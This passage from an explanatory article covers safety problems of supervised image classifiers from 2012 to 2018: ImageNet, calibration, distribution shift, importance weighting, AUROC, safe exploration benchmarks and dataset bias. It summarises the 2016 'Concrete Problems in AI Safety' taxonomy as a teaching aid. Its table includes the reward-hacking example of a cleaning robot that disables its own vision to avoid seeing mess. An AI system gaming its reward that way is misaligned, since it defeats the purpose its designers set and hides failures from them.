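# Safety problems of supervised deep learning before language models, 2012 to 2018

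## How image classifiers were trained and tested from 2012

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "healthy retina" and "diseased retina". From 2012 the standard way to build one was deep learning, which uses a neural network, a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure set the weights using pictures that people had already labelled, so engineers no longer wrote rules for telling the classes apart. Error rates on standard tests fell steeply over the next few years, and hospitals, police forces and car makers began to use the technology. It then failed in ways that the test scores had not shown. It misjudged some groups of people far more often than others, lost accuracy at new hospitals, and gave a different answer when someone altered a picture too slightly for a person to notice.

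### Learning from labelled pictures

In supervised learning, a model learns from examples labelled with the right answer. The best-known collection of such examples, ImageNet, held about 14 million labelled photographs by 2014. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), who ran an annual competition on part of it, describe the labelling in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. The organisers searched for each class name in several languages on image search engines, then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to confirm that each photograph showed the object. Several workers voted on each image, and a class like "Burmese cat" needed more votes than "cat". When the organisers later checked 1,500 test images by hand, they found five wrong labels. The competition used 1,000 classes and, from 2012, 1,281,167 training images.

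Convolutional networks came to dominate the competition. A picture enters the network as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). The first layer slides small filters, each a block of weights, over the grid. At every position, the computer multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products. The sum is large where the patch resembles the filter's pattern, such as an edge. The next layer runs its own filters over those results, and so on, which lets later layers respond to larger and more elaborate patterns. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton of the University of Toronto, described the design that others copied. Their network had 60 million weights and five convolutional layers, the first with 96 filters of 11 by 11 pixels, followed by three layers in which every unit draws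 on all the outputs of the layer before.

The last layer produces one score for each class. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of class k = exp(score of k) ÷ sum of exp(score) over all classes

Suppose a network that sorts pictures into three classes gives a picture the scores 4, 2 and 0. The softmax function takes the exponentials of these scores, 54.6, 7.4 and 1, and divides each by their sum, 63.0. The resulting probabilities are about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 (rounding makes them add to slightly more than one), so the network predicts the first class. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) defines the network's confidence as the highest softmax probability, here 0.87. This calculation does not guarantee that predictions made with 87% confidence are right 87% of the time. How closely confidence matches accuracy is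 called calibration.

Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so scores of 104, 102 and 100 would give the same probability of 0.87. The probabilities always add up to one, so a network with classes only for cats, dogs and horses must divide all of its probability among those three, even when the photograph shows a teapot.

### The loss and gradient descent

Training uses a number called the loss to measure how wrong the network is. For one picture, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class. In the example above, the loss is 0.14 if the first class is correct, 2.14 if the second is, and 4.14 if the third is, so a confident mistake gives a much larger loss than a hesitant one. The goal of training is to make the average loss over the training set as small as possible.

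Training lowers the loss by gradient descent. For every weight, the computer works out how fast the loss would rise or fall if that weight grew slightly, then moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Suppose three classes have scores of 4, 2 and 0, and the first class is correct. The slope of the loss with respect to the correct class's score is that class's probability minus one, and for any other class it is that class's probability, so the slopes are −0.13, 0.12 and 0.02. Moving each score against its slope by a full step changes the scores to 4.13, 1.88 and −0.02, which raises the probability of the correct class from 0.87 to 0.89. In a real network the scores can't be adjusted directly, so the computer carries the slopes back through the layers and adjusts the weights that produced the scores. Krizhevsky and colleagues adjusted the weights once for every batch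 of 128 images, and their training took five to six days on two graphics processors.

The training loss is an average over all the images, so a kind of picture that makes up one image in a thousand has very little influence on the weights. The loss also depends only on the probability the network gives the correct class. If nearly every boat in the training photographs sits on water, a filter that responds to water lowers the loss too, and nothing in the procedure favours a filter that responds to hulls instead.

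### The held-out test set and the 2012 result

A large network can fit its training examples without learning anything that carries over to new ones, so a low training loss is weak evidence that it will classify new images well. Krizhevsky and colleagues trained a network with 60 million weights on about 1.2 million images, and they calculated that a label chosen from 1,000 classes supplies only ten bits of information. To reduce overfitting, they trained on random crops and mirror images of each photograph and used dropout, which switches off a random half of the units in two of the layers at each step.

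The main safeguard is the held-out test set, which consists of labelled examples from the same source as the training data that developers keep out of training and use only to measure accuracy. For the ImageNet competition, the organisers collected extra photographs by the same search method and split them at random into 50,000 validation images, which teams could use to tune their designs, and 100,000 test images. From 2011 the organisers kept the test labels secret, and teams submitted their predictions to a server that scored them.

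The main measure was top-5 error, the share of test images for which the correct label is not among the network's five most probable classes. A photograph often shows several objects but has only one label, so top-5 error does not count it as a mistake if the network ranks another object first, as long as the correct label is among its five guesses. Top-1 error, the share of images for which the most probable class is wrong, is stricter and much higher. On the 2010 test set, the Toronto network had a top-5 error of 17.0% and a top-1 error of 37.5%.

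In the 2012 competition, the Toronto team had a top-5 error of 16.4%, or 15.3% with extra training images. The next four teams all used hand-designed image features and had errors between 26.2% and 29.6%, no better than the previous year's winner. Because other methods had nearly stopped improving, the ten-point gap quickly persuaded people, and in 2013 the vast majority of entries used deep convolutional networks.

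Classification error kept falling. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) made it possible to train networks of up to 152 layers, and its networks won that year's ImageNet contest. An entry based on *Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks* (2017) won the last one. The organisers then retired the classification contest, which had essentially done its job, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

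| Year | Winning entry | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC (hand-designed features) | 28.2% |
| 2011 | XRCE (hand-designed features) | 25.8% |
| 2012 | SuperVision, the Toronto network | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% |
| 2016 | Trimps-Soushen | 2.99% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% |

People often concluded that machines had overtaken humans by comparing these figures with a human error rate of about 5%, which Russakovsky and colleagues measured on one person. That person practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500 with an error of 5.1%. A second person, who practised on only 100, got 12.0% of 258 images wrong. Over a third of the first person's errors came from fine distinctions, such as between breeds of dog, which GoogLeNet rarely got wrong. About a fifth of GoogLeNet's errors involved small or thin objects, which caused none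 of the first person's errors, and 13% involved photographs altered with a colour or contrast filter.

Accuracy also varied widely between classes, which the average did not show. Russakovsky and colleagues took the best result that any entry from 2012 to 2014 had achieved on each class. By this generous measure, 121 of the 1,000 classes had no errors, but accuracy on the hardest class was 59%.

### Where the classifiers went to work

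Image classifiers were first used in products to tag photos. In May 2013 Google let users search their own photos without labelling them. Rosenberg (2013), of Google's image search team, explained in *Improving Photo Search* that software generated the tags from the photos' visual content, covering thousands of concepts such as flower or jet ski. Google Research's *Building a deeper understanding of images* listed image search, YouTube and self-driving cars as other applications of the same advances. By 2018 companies were also selling software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph of their face. By then car makers were also using image recognition in driver-assistance systems, which steer or brake while a human driver remains responsible.

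On April 11, 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration announced that it would allow the sale of IDx-DR, a program that examines photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes. The program recommends either referral to an eye specialist or another screening in 12 months, according to ACP's *First AI device approved to detect diabetes-related eye problems* (2018). It was the first device the agency allowed to give a screening decision without a clinician also interpreting the image, according to Reuters' *U.S. FDA approves AI device to detect diabetic eye disease* (2018). A wrong "screen again in 12 months" can do far more harm than a wrong tag on a holiday photograph, because the patient may lose some sight and no specialist looks at the picture to catch the error.

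### The assumption behind the score

A test score is useful for predicting how well a classifier will do on pictures that nobody has labelled yet. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) explains the reasoning. Researchers want to know the classifier's error rate over the whole source of pictures, called the "distribution". They can't measure that directly, so they measure the error on a sample from the source and assume that future pictures will come from the same place.

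If the assumption holds, a test on 10,000 images measures accuracy to within about one percentage point either way, at the usual 95% level. If it does not hold, that margin does not apply, and a larger test set from the old source will not help. This failure is called distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Pictures from the training source are called in-distribution, and pictures from a different source are called out-of-distribution.

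A shift can be just a change in how often each kind of input appears. Suppose a classifier is right on 95% of daytime photographs and 70% of night-time ones, and one test photograph in ten was taken at night. Its test accuracy is 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 70 = 92.5%. In a security camera that takes six photographs in ten at night, its accuracy on each kind stays the same, but its overall accuracy drops to 0.4 × 95 + 0.6 × 70 = 80%.

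### AUROC

Accuracy can also mislead when one class is rare. In a clinic where 90% of patients are healthy, a program that always answers "healthy" is 90% accurate but finds no disease. *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information* (2020) gives the same warning and defines the usual alternative, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC, or AUC in medical papers). AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case, a patient with the disease, gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one.

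For a classifier that detects a disease, the AUROC is the fraction of pairs of one sick and one healthy patient in which the sick patient gets the higher score. If two sick patients score 0.9 and 0.4 and two healthy patients score 0.5 and 0.2, there are four pairs of one sick and one healthy patient. The sick patient scores higher in every pair except 0.4 and 0.5, so the AUROC is 0.75. A tie counts as half a pair, as in the formula in *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves* (2019). Random scores give 0.5 on average and a perfect ordering gives 1.

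The name comes from a graph. Someone who uses the scores must choose a threshold and treat every patient above it as positive. Lowering the threshold flags more of the sick patients but also more of the healthy ones, and the curve plots the share of sick patients flagged against the share of healthy patients flagged. For the four patients, the curve is at 0.5 over the left half of the graph and at 1 over the right half, so the area under it is 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) includes a proof that the area and the pair count agree in general.

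AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Dividing all four scores by ten would leave it at 0.75, but a clinic that refers every patient who scores above 0.5 would then refer nobody. A high AUROC is therefore no evidence that the threshold is right or that a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of disease.

### The reader's task

Someone who has an image classifier with a good score on a held-out test set must decide whether to let it act on real pictures. A sensible place to start is a 2016 research agenda that gave AI safety researchers a vocabulary for what can go wrong at this point. The practical work begins with checking what and whom the training images show. The next steps are to count errors separately for each group of people, test the classifier on newly collected and degraded images, and then try to find out which cues it relies on and whether retraining can make it rely less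 on misleading ones. After that, the person needs to know how the classifier behaves on images altered on purpose to fool it, whether its stated confidence matches its accuracy, and whether it can flag an input unlike anything in its training data. These checks have mattered most in hospitals, where scanners and patients differ from one hospital to the next, and on public roads, where a car has to act before anyone can review the prediction.

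## How a 2016 paper framed these failures as AI safety problems

In June 2016, six researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a list of ways in which a machine learning system can do harm that its makers did not intend. Much of the public discussion of AI accidents at the time concerned machines far more intelligent than people. The researchers thought that such scenarios invited speculation, and that people could already study the underlying failures in ordinary systems. Their list included both a classifier that gives a confident wrong diagnosis and a robot that breaks things while it learns.

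### Accidents and where they come from

Amodei and colleagues describe an accident as a situation where a designer had some task in mind, but the system built for it "produced harmful and unexpected results". The definition excludes both deliberate misuse and harm that the designer foresaw and accepted.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* sorts accidents by where the design process went wrong. A designer may give the system the wrong objective, or may know the right one but lack the time or money to check often whether the system meets it. Even with the right objective, the system may behave badly because its training data were too few or badly chosen, or because the model was too simple. The paper illustrates the five resulting problems with an imaginary robot that cleans offices.

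| What went wrong | Problem | What the cleaning robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong objective | Negative side effects | Knocks over a vase because that is the faster way to clean |
| Wrong objective | Reward hacking | Earns reward for seeing no mess, so it disables its own vision |
| Objective too expensive to check often | Scalable oversight | Cannot ask about every stray object, so it may throw out a phone along with the sweet wrappers |
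| Poor data or learning | Safe exploration | Experiments with mopping and puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet |
| Poor data or learning | Distributional shift | Uses on a factory floor the methods it learned in an office |

Distributional shift, usually called distribution shift, affects image classifiers used outside the laboratory. Safe exploration matters when a machine that learns by acting uses a classifier to see.

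### Two demands on a model in a new place

Amodei and colleagues consider a model trained on one distribution and used on another, where the developers have plenty of labelled data from the first and little or none from the second. They want a model that often performs well on the new distribution and detects when it is performing badly, so that it can act cautiously or ask a person for help.

Some of the authors had built speech recognition systems and seen why the second demand matters. A system trained on clean recordings did very badly on noisy ones, yet was often highly confident in its wrong transcriptions.

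Suppose two classifiers each classify 1,000 scans at a new hospital and each gets 800 right. The first marks 250 scans as doubtful, including 180 of its 200 errors, and doctors check those again, so 20 errors go unchecked. The second marks none, so all 200 of its errors go unchecked. The second is far more dangerous, even though both have the same accuracy.

Evaluators test the first demand by counting errors by group, trying newly collected, degraded and deliberately altered images, and checking which cues the predictions rely on. Testing the second demand requires comparing confidence with accuracy and using methods that flag unfamiliar inputs. The system also needs a way to respond to a flag, and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is less hopeful about that. A doctor can look at a flagged scan again, but a machine that must act within a second may have no time to ask anyone.

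### Covariate shift and importance weighting

The oldest mathematical treatment of the first demand assumes covariate shift ("covariate" is a statistical term for an input). Under this assumption, the mix of inputs can change between training and use, but the probability of each label given the input must stay the same. The assumption holds for a street camera that records a larger share of night scenes than its training set contained, provided that a given night scene would get the same label in both settings.

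If the assumption holds, old data can stand in for new data through importance weighting. Each labelled example gets the weight

weight of x = p*(x) ÷ p₀(x)

where p₀(x) is how common the input x was in training and p*(x) is how common it is in use. Averaging over the old data multiplies each example's loss by p₀(x), the weight cancels that factor and puts p*(x) in its place, and the result is the average loss in the new setting.

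The classifier in the earlier example is right on 95% of daytime photographs and 70% of night-time ones. Night-time photographs make up 10% of the test set and 60% of the photographs taken in use, so each one gets a weight of 0.6 ÷ 0.1 = 6, and each daytime one gets 0.4 ÷ 0.9 = 0.44. A test set of 1,000 contains 855 correct daytime answers and 70 correct night-time ones. The weighted accuracy is (855 × 0.44 + 70 × 6) ÷ 1,000, or 80% before rounding the weights. This is the camera's accuracy in use, calculated without labelling any new photographs.

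The estimate is less precise, though, because 100 night photographs now carry 60% of the total weight. Statisticians measure this loss by the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here it is about 265, so the 1,000 photographs give roughly as much precision as 265 taken by the new camera. *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2020) relates this figure to how well a reweighted model performs on new data. If the old test set had only one night photograph in 1,000, that photograph would have a weight of 600 and the effective sample size would fall below three. If it had none, reweighting could not correct for the missing night photographs.

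### When the weights have infinite variance

With inputs that vary continuously, the trouble can be worse. Amodei and colleagues warn that the variance of the weighted estimate is very large or even infinite unless the two distributions are close together. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, worked out when this happens for bell curves. Let the training data have spread σ₀ and the data in use have spread σ*, both centred on zero. The variance depends on the average squared weight, which is the integral of p*(x)² ÷ p₀(x). Far from the centre, that quantity behaves like

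exp(−x² × (1/σ*² − 1/(2σ₀²)))

It shrinks towards zero only if 2σ₀² is larger than σ*², so the training spread must exceed about 0.71 times the spread in use. Below that, the integral is infinite because a few rare training points far from the centre, where the new data are much more common than the old, get enormous weights and determine the result.

Cortes and colleagues showed the effect in a small experiment with two-dimensional points. When the training data was 0.75 times as spread out as the target data, a classifier trained with importance weights learned quickly. When the ratio was 0.3, its error stayed close to 50%, no better than guessing, even with 5,000 training points.

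Unbounded weights do not always prevent learning. The blog post *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"* (2012) gives the example of two bell curves of equal spread whose centres differ by only 0.05. The curves look nearly identical, yet the ratio between them grows without limit far from the centre. The ratio's variance stays finite because those extreme points almost never occur. Cortes and colleagues proved that learning still succeeds in such cases, but more slowly. Halving their bound on the error takes about 6.3 times as much data, compared with four times when the weights are bounded.

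Capping the largest weights is a common fix that reduces variance but adds some bias. Cortes and colleagues found that capping does not always help. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) describes the unbounded case as still understudied and proposes a new method that truncates an estimated ratio. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) gives a mathematical reason for penalising large weights while a network learns the ratio.

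All of this requires knowing the ratio, which nobody knows for photographs. Estimating it is as hard as estimating a probability density, which the 2012 blog post calls "rather hard indeed in high dimensions". A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 dimensions.

Besides estimating a model's accuracy, developers can use the weights to retrain it, by multiplying each example's loss by its weight. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested this on a range of networks and datasets. The weights changed the networks early in training, but the effect faded with further training, as long as the network could separate the classes in its training data. Once a network classifies every training picture correctly, giving some pictures more weight changes it little. A penalty on large network weights and batch normalisation, both standard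 training techniques, restored part of the effect, but they offer no principled way to set its size. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later gave a theoretical account of the fading, and a small replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), found it again. Weighting therefore remains useful for estimating accuracy when the shift is a change in the proportions of a few known kinds of picture, but it is a weak way to repair a deep network.

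### Why nobody can test the assumption

Amodei and colleagues regard covariate shift as a very strong assumption and, worse for safety, an untestable one. Testing it would require labels for the new data, which the developers lack. Suppose that doctors at a second clinic refer patients at an earlier stage of disease. The same photograph of a retina could then be labelled "healthy" at the first clinic and "refer" at the second. The developers cannot detect this difference from unlabelled photographs, and the weighted accuracy will look fine.

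*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) had already shown how little the covariate shift assumption guarantees. If no input appears in both datasets, which is normal for photographs, any labels are consistent with it. In one of the paper's examples, the inputs are evenly spaced points on a line. Every other point is in the training data and has the label 0, while the points between are in the data encountered in use and have the label 1. Covariate shift holds because no point has two labels, and the two sets of inputs can be arbitrarily close together. A classifier that always answers 0 makes no errors in training but is wrong on every input in use.

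Ben-David and colleagues also constructed pairs of tasks that look the same to a developer who has labelled old data and unlabelled new data. Reweighting greatly improves the result on one task in each pair and badly damages it on the other. Labelling some pictures from the new setting solves this problem, and a few hundred are often enough to expose a large drop in accuracy.

Amodei and colleagues also considered training on many different distributions in the hope that the model would cope with a new one, which one of the authors had found to work for speech. They also discussed estimating a model's error rate from unlabelled data by assuming something about the pattern of its errors, for example that several predictors make their mistakes independently. In principle, this method could warn of failures even where accurate prediction is impossible.

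### Why trial and error is dangerous

An image classifier learns from a fixed set of labelled pictures, and its mistakes during training hurt nobody. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries actions and receives a number called the reward, and training makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. To find better actions, the agent must sometimes explore, which means taking actions that don't look best based on what it has learned so far. Exploration is risky because the agent can't yet predict the consequences of those actions.

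One common exploration method, epsilon-greedy, has the agent act at random a small fraction of the time. A robot that makes ten decisions a second and picks 1% of them at random takes 360 random actions an hour. In a video game, a random action can at worst lose a life, but it can crash a real helicopter. Amodei and colleagues add that more sophisticated exploration could be more harmful than random actions, because an agent that consistently follows a bad plan carries out more of it.

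Engineers usually handle this by writing a rule for each known danger, such as a command to climb whenever the helicopter is too low. That works when the dangers are few and the designers know them all. For an agent that runs a power grid, nobody can list them all in advance. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" therefore reviews six more general approaches from earlier research.

- Risk-sensitive criteria change what the agent maximises. Suppose one route always earns 40 points, and another earns 50 points 99 times in 100 and loses 500 the other time. The second has the better average, 44.5, and an ordinary agent takes it. An agent that also counts the worst case or the variance takes the first.
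- Demonstrations by an expert give the agent a sound starting policy (a policy is a rule for choosing actions), so it needs to explore less and can stay near what the expert did.
- Simulation moves the mistakes into a computer model of the world. Some real-world exploration will probably always remain, because no simulator captures everything.
- Bounded exploration lets the agent try anything inside a region where even the worst action is recoverable, such as high in the air for a small drone.
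- Oversight by a trusted policy allows a risky action only if a known safe controller could recover from it. The agent may dive as long as the controller could pull out in time.
- Human oversight sends doubtful actions to a person. The agent may need to act too often or too fast for anyone to judge, so it must first be able to tell which actions are risky.

Held, McCarthy and colleagues (2017), in *Probabilistically Safe Policy Transfer*, built a version of bounded exploration for a robot arm that had trained in simulation and then had to adapt to the real world. The arm starts with very little force. After each round of trials, the method estimates how often the arm breaks a safety rule, adds an allowance for how much that rate could rise in the next round, and sets the force limit so that

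rate of violations × force limit = permitted damage

If the permitted damage is 2 units and the arm might break the rule half the time, the force limit is 4. If the rate falls to one in ten, the limit rises to 20. The method assumes that damage grows in proportion to force, and Held and colleagues do not offer it as a complete solution to robot safety.

### The benchmarks that followed

Amodei and colleagues had asked for sets of toy environments in which careless agents come to harm. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) at DeepMind provided one such set in *AI Safety Gridworlds*. Each world is at most ten by ten squares and is built for a particular safety problem. Some worlds, including those for side effects and reward hacking, have a hidden score for safe behaviour that differs from the reward the agent sees.

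In the safe exploration world, a robot must cross an island to a goal without touching the water, and it receives its distance from the water at every step. A2C and Rainbow, two leading learning methods of the time, both learned the route only after entering the water more than 100 times. Neither had a way to use the distance signal as a limit.

Leike and colleagues trained agents on a single map with a bridge over lava, then moved the bridge by one square to test them under distribution shift. The agents earned 50 points for reaching the goal and lost one for each step. After a million training steps, Rainbow averaged −72.5 on the altered map and A2C −78.5. Some agents ran straight into the lava, and others bumped into the same wall until time ran out. Training on a single map makes the test severe, but a one-square change is about as small as a shift can be.

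In November 2019, OpenAI released a larger benchmark, *Safety Gym*, in which simulated robots reach goals, press buttons or push boxes in cluttered spaces whose layout changes at every attempt. The accompanying paper, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei), argues for specifying safety separately from the reward. If a single reward covers both, the designer has to guess how heavily to penalise a collision. The agent learns to collide if the penalty is too small, and may learn nothing if it is too large. The paper favours constrained reinforcement learning, in which the agent maximises reward while keeping its expected number of unsafe events below a limit. It also counts unsafe events over the whole of training, because harm done while the agent is learning matters too.

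The results below are averages over 18 environments, relative to PPO, a standard method with no safety limit. Two of the methods use a penalty that grows whenever the agent exceeds the limit. CPO instead calculates a new penalty at each update.

| Method | Reward | Final excess over the safety limit | Rate of unsafe events in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no limit | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO, no limit | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
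| PPO with growing penalty | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO with growing penalty | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The growing penalties nearly eliminated the excess by the end, but they reduced the reward by two thirds or more. About a quarter of the unsafe events still happened along the way. Ray and colleagues also accept that someone must still define what counts as unsafe, and that a mistake in the definition would carry over into the agent. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a benchmark for side effects and described the problem as large and unsolved.

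The most widely used agents of 2025 and 2026 are language models that write code and operate software. Their developers usually train them in isolated copies of computer systems, which applies the simulation remedy in a new setting. This limits the harm from mistakes only while the isolation holds and the copy resembles the real system, so it reduces the danger of exploration without removing it. Distribution shift also persists. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports that large language models still produce inappropriate content when inputs differ from those in training, despite substantial work to prevent it.

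### Old problems under a new name

Neither distributional shift nor safe exploration was a new problem in 2016. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) traces covariate shift to a 2000 statistics paper and the related problem of biased data selection to 1979. Machine learning researchers had already been working on both under the name "dataset shift". Safe reinforcement learning had enough literature for survey articles in 2014 and 2015. Amodei and colleagues acknowledged that the problems were not new, and called safe exploration arguably the most studied of their five problems.

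"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" contributed a single list that put these failures alongside side effects and reward hacking, which had been studied far less, and proposed experiments for each. Work on dataset shift had mostly aimed to improve accuracy on the new data, but the paper treated a model's ability to detect its own failures as equally important. It also argued that the stakes would rise as systems moved from giving recommendations to acting by themselves.

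The list's effect on research is hard to measure. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, counted publications up to 2019 and found that safety research increased markedly from 2015, so the 2016 paper cannot have started the rise. They still classed safe exploration and distribution shift as emerging topics. The 2016 paper's influence is clearer in the benchmarks, whose designers took several problems directly from it.

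### The dispute over the word "accident"

Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, compared the list with real failures. Their short workshop paper appeared online in January 2024, though its newest references are from 2020. They accept that the vocabulary fits many of the failures, but object that it directs attention to the designer and the algorithm, when investigators often found the cause in an organisation.

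Their strongest case is the Uber test car that killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The software failed to identify her as a pedestrian as she crossed away from a crosswalk, which looks like a failure under unfamiliar conditions. Everyone involved expected the test software to fail sometimes, so the car had a human operator, but she was looking at her phone. Uber's managers could review how operators behaved but rarely did. The US National Transportation Safety Board blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture".

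Another case is weaker. The M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Texas spent $62 million on an IBM Watson system meant to advise on cancer treatment. Privacy law kept the system from using patient records, so it learned from guidelines and journal articles, and its advice was often too general to use. Raji and Dobbe attribute the project's closure partly to the system's failure to adapt to a new drug in 2018, but the article they cite for the closure dates from 2017.

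Raji and Dobbe also point to harm that involves no malfunction. Developers of face recognition collect images of millions of people's faces, and poorly paid workers label disturbing images. The 2016 definition of an accident excludes such harm because an accident has to be unexpected, and these practices are planned. It also excludes harm from a face classifier that a company sells despite knowing that it fails more often on some groups. Raji and Dobbe want the people whom a system affects to have a say in its safety requirements. Dobbe (2025) repeated the criticism in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, a response to the International AI Safety Report.

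Amodei and colleagues focused on accidents because machine learning researchers could study them by experiment. They listed privacy, fairness, security and policy as separate problems and strongly supported work on them. They also argued that the same mistakes recur across very different tasks, so a general remedy could help designers who would otherwise have to foresee each failure on their own. The Tempe case doesn't refute their reasoning, since a better detector might have prevented the death regardless of the company's culture.

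It does expose a weakness in the second demand. A classifier's warning prevents harm only if someone is watching, has time to respond and works for an organisation that checks warnings. Even if a model reliably flags its doubtful cases, an evaluator still has to find out who receives the flags and what they do with them.

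## Checking what the training images contain

An evaluator can predict many of a classifier's failures without running it by finding out where its training pictures came from, how photographers framed them and who labelled them. Researchers began measuring the effects of these choices shortly before deep learning became the dominant method, and today's collections of billions of web pictures still have many of the same distortions.

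### How a collection goes wrong

In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (2011), Torralba and Efros traced the distortions to four sources, including selection, capture and label bias. Selection bias comes from which pictures the collectors gather, for example many city streets but few villages. Capture bias comes from how people take photographs. They usually put the object in the middle, and when Torralba and Efros searched Google Images for "mug", almost every mug had its handle on the right. Label bias arises when annotators use different words for the same thing, such as "grass" and "lawn".

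They thought researchers paid the least attention to negative set bias, which is bias in the pictures that do not show the object. For example, including many pictures of rivers and lakes without boats would keep a classifier from relying on water to find boats.

According to *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019), ImageNet's organisers took their class names from a list of English nouns, and only about one search result in ten showed the thing named. The workers who checked the results could remove wrong pictures but could not add kinds of picture that the search engines had never returned.

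### Guessing which collection a picture came from

If several collections were all fair samples of the visual world, nobody could tell which one a picture came from. Torralba and Efros tested this with a game called "Name That Dataset". They took 1,000 pictures from each of 12 collections and trained a simple classifier to name the source. It was right 39% of the time on new pictures, against 8% for random guessing. With pictures from five collections cropped to show only cars, it was right 61% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Among the car pictures, Caltech-101 had mostly side views, and ImageNet had a lot of racing cars.

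They then trained a car classifier on each of six collections and tested it on all six. The scores below are average precision, which is high when a classifier ranks the pictures with cars above those without.

| Collection | Trained and tested on it | Trained on it, tested on the other five | Trained on each of the other five, tested on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUN09 | 28.2 | 19.8 | 10.6 |
| LabelMe | 34.0 | 24.5 | 28.5 |
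| PASCAL VOC | 35.2 | 32.6 | 22.7 |
| ImageNet | 57.4 | 34.4 | 29.4 |
| Caltech-101 | 96.9 | 26.7 | 39.4 |
| MSRC | 68.4 | 26.8 | 34.1 |
| Average | 53.4 | 27.5 | 27.5 |

On average, the score fell by almost half on pictures from other datasets. Training on Caltech-101 gave a nearly perfect score on its own pictures but one of the weaker scores elsewhere. A fall can also mean that the other pictures are harder, so the last column compares scores on the same test pictures when only the training pictures change. The scores still drop.

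Extra training images help little when they come from a different source than the test images. Torralba and Efros estimated that one LabelMe car picture was worth 0.26 of a PASCAL picture to a classifier tested on PASCAL. A modest improvement would have taken about ten times the 1,250 PASCAL pictures available, equivalent to roughly 50,000 LabelMe pictures.

These classifiers used hand-designed features, but *A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias* (2015) made the same comparison with features from a convolutional network and found a gap nearly as large. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the guessing game with three web collections of 12 million to a billion pictures. Their network named the source correctly 84.7% of the time, compared with 45.4% for twenty machine learning researchers and 33.3% for random guessing.

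That figure probably overstates how much the contents differ. *What Are We Really Measuring?* (Saleknia and Sabokrou, 2026) showed that the networks were partly relying on traces left by resizing, which differ because the collections hold pictures of different typical sizes. When three such networks were given 1,000 meaningless textures of 100 by 100 pixels, a common size in the DataComp collection, they assigned between 746 and 831 of them to DataComp. Grouping the real pictures by content alone recovered the source only 46.95% of the time. I would not conclude that the contents are nearly identical, because a simple classifier trained on the same content features still identified the source 66.9% of the time.

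The test is still worth running, but only once all the pictures have the same size and compression. Such traces can also mislead a classifier. *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging* (2025) found that networks could tell public chest X-ray collections apart by brightness and texture. If most of the sick patients come from one collection, a classifier can use those differences to predict who is sick.

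Mixing sources helps somewhat. Liu and He trained models on each of six collections and on an equal mixture of the same total size. Each model trained on a single collection did best on that collection, but the mixture had the best average. Khosla, Zhou and colleagues had earlier proposed, in *Undoing the Damage of Dataset Bias* (2012), learning one set of weights shared across collections and a separate correction for each.

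### Where the photographs were taken

In *No Classification without Representation*, Shankar, Halpern and colleagues (2017) used web addresses and surrounding text to identify the country of origin of pictures in ImageNet and in Open Images, a Google collection of 9 million pictures. They could locate about 2 million of the Open Images pictures and a smaller share of ImageNet's.

| Country | ImageNet | Open Images |
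|---|---|---|
| United States | about 45% | 32% |
| India | 2.1% | 2% |
| China | 1% | 1% |

To see whether this affected predictions, they asked workers in Hyderabad, India, to find web pictures from their own community for various labels. A network trained on ImageNet often labelled bridegrooms in these pictures "chain mail", a kind of armour. The network trained on Open Images also gave the bridegroom pictures much lower probabilities than the standard test pictures. The workers used web search, which relies partly on image classifiers, so the hardest pictures may not have turned up and the real gap could be wider.

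### Household objects and income

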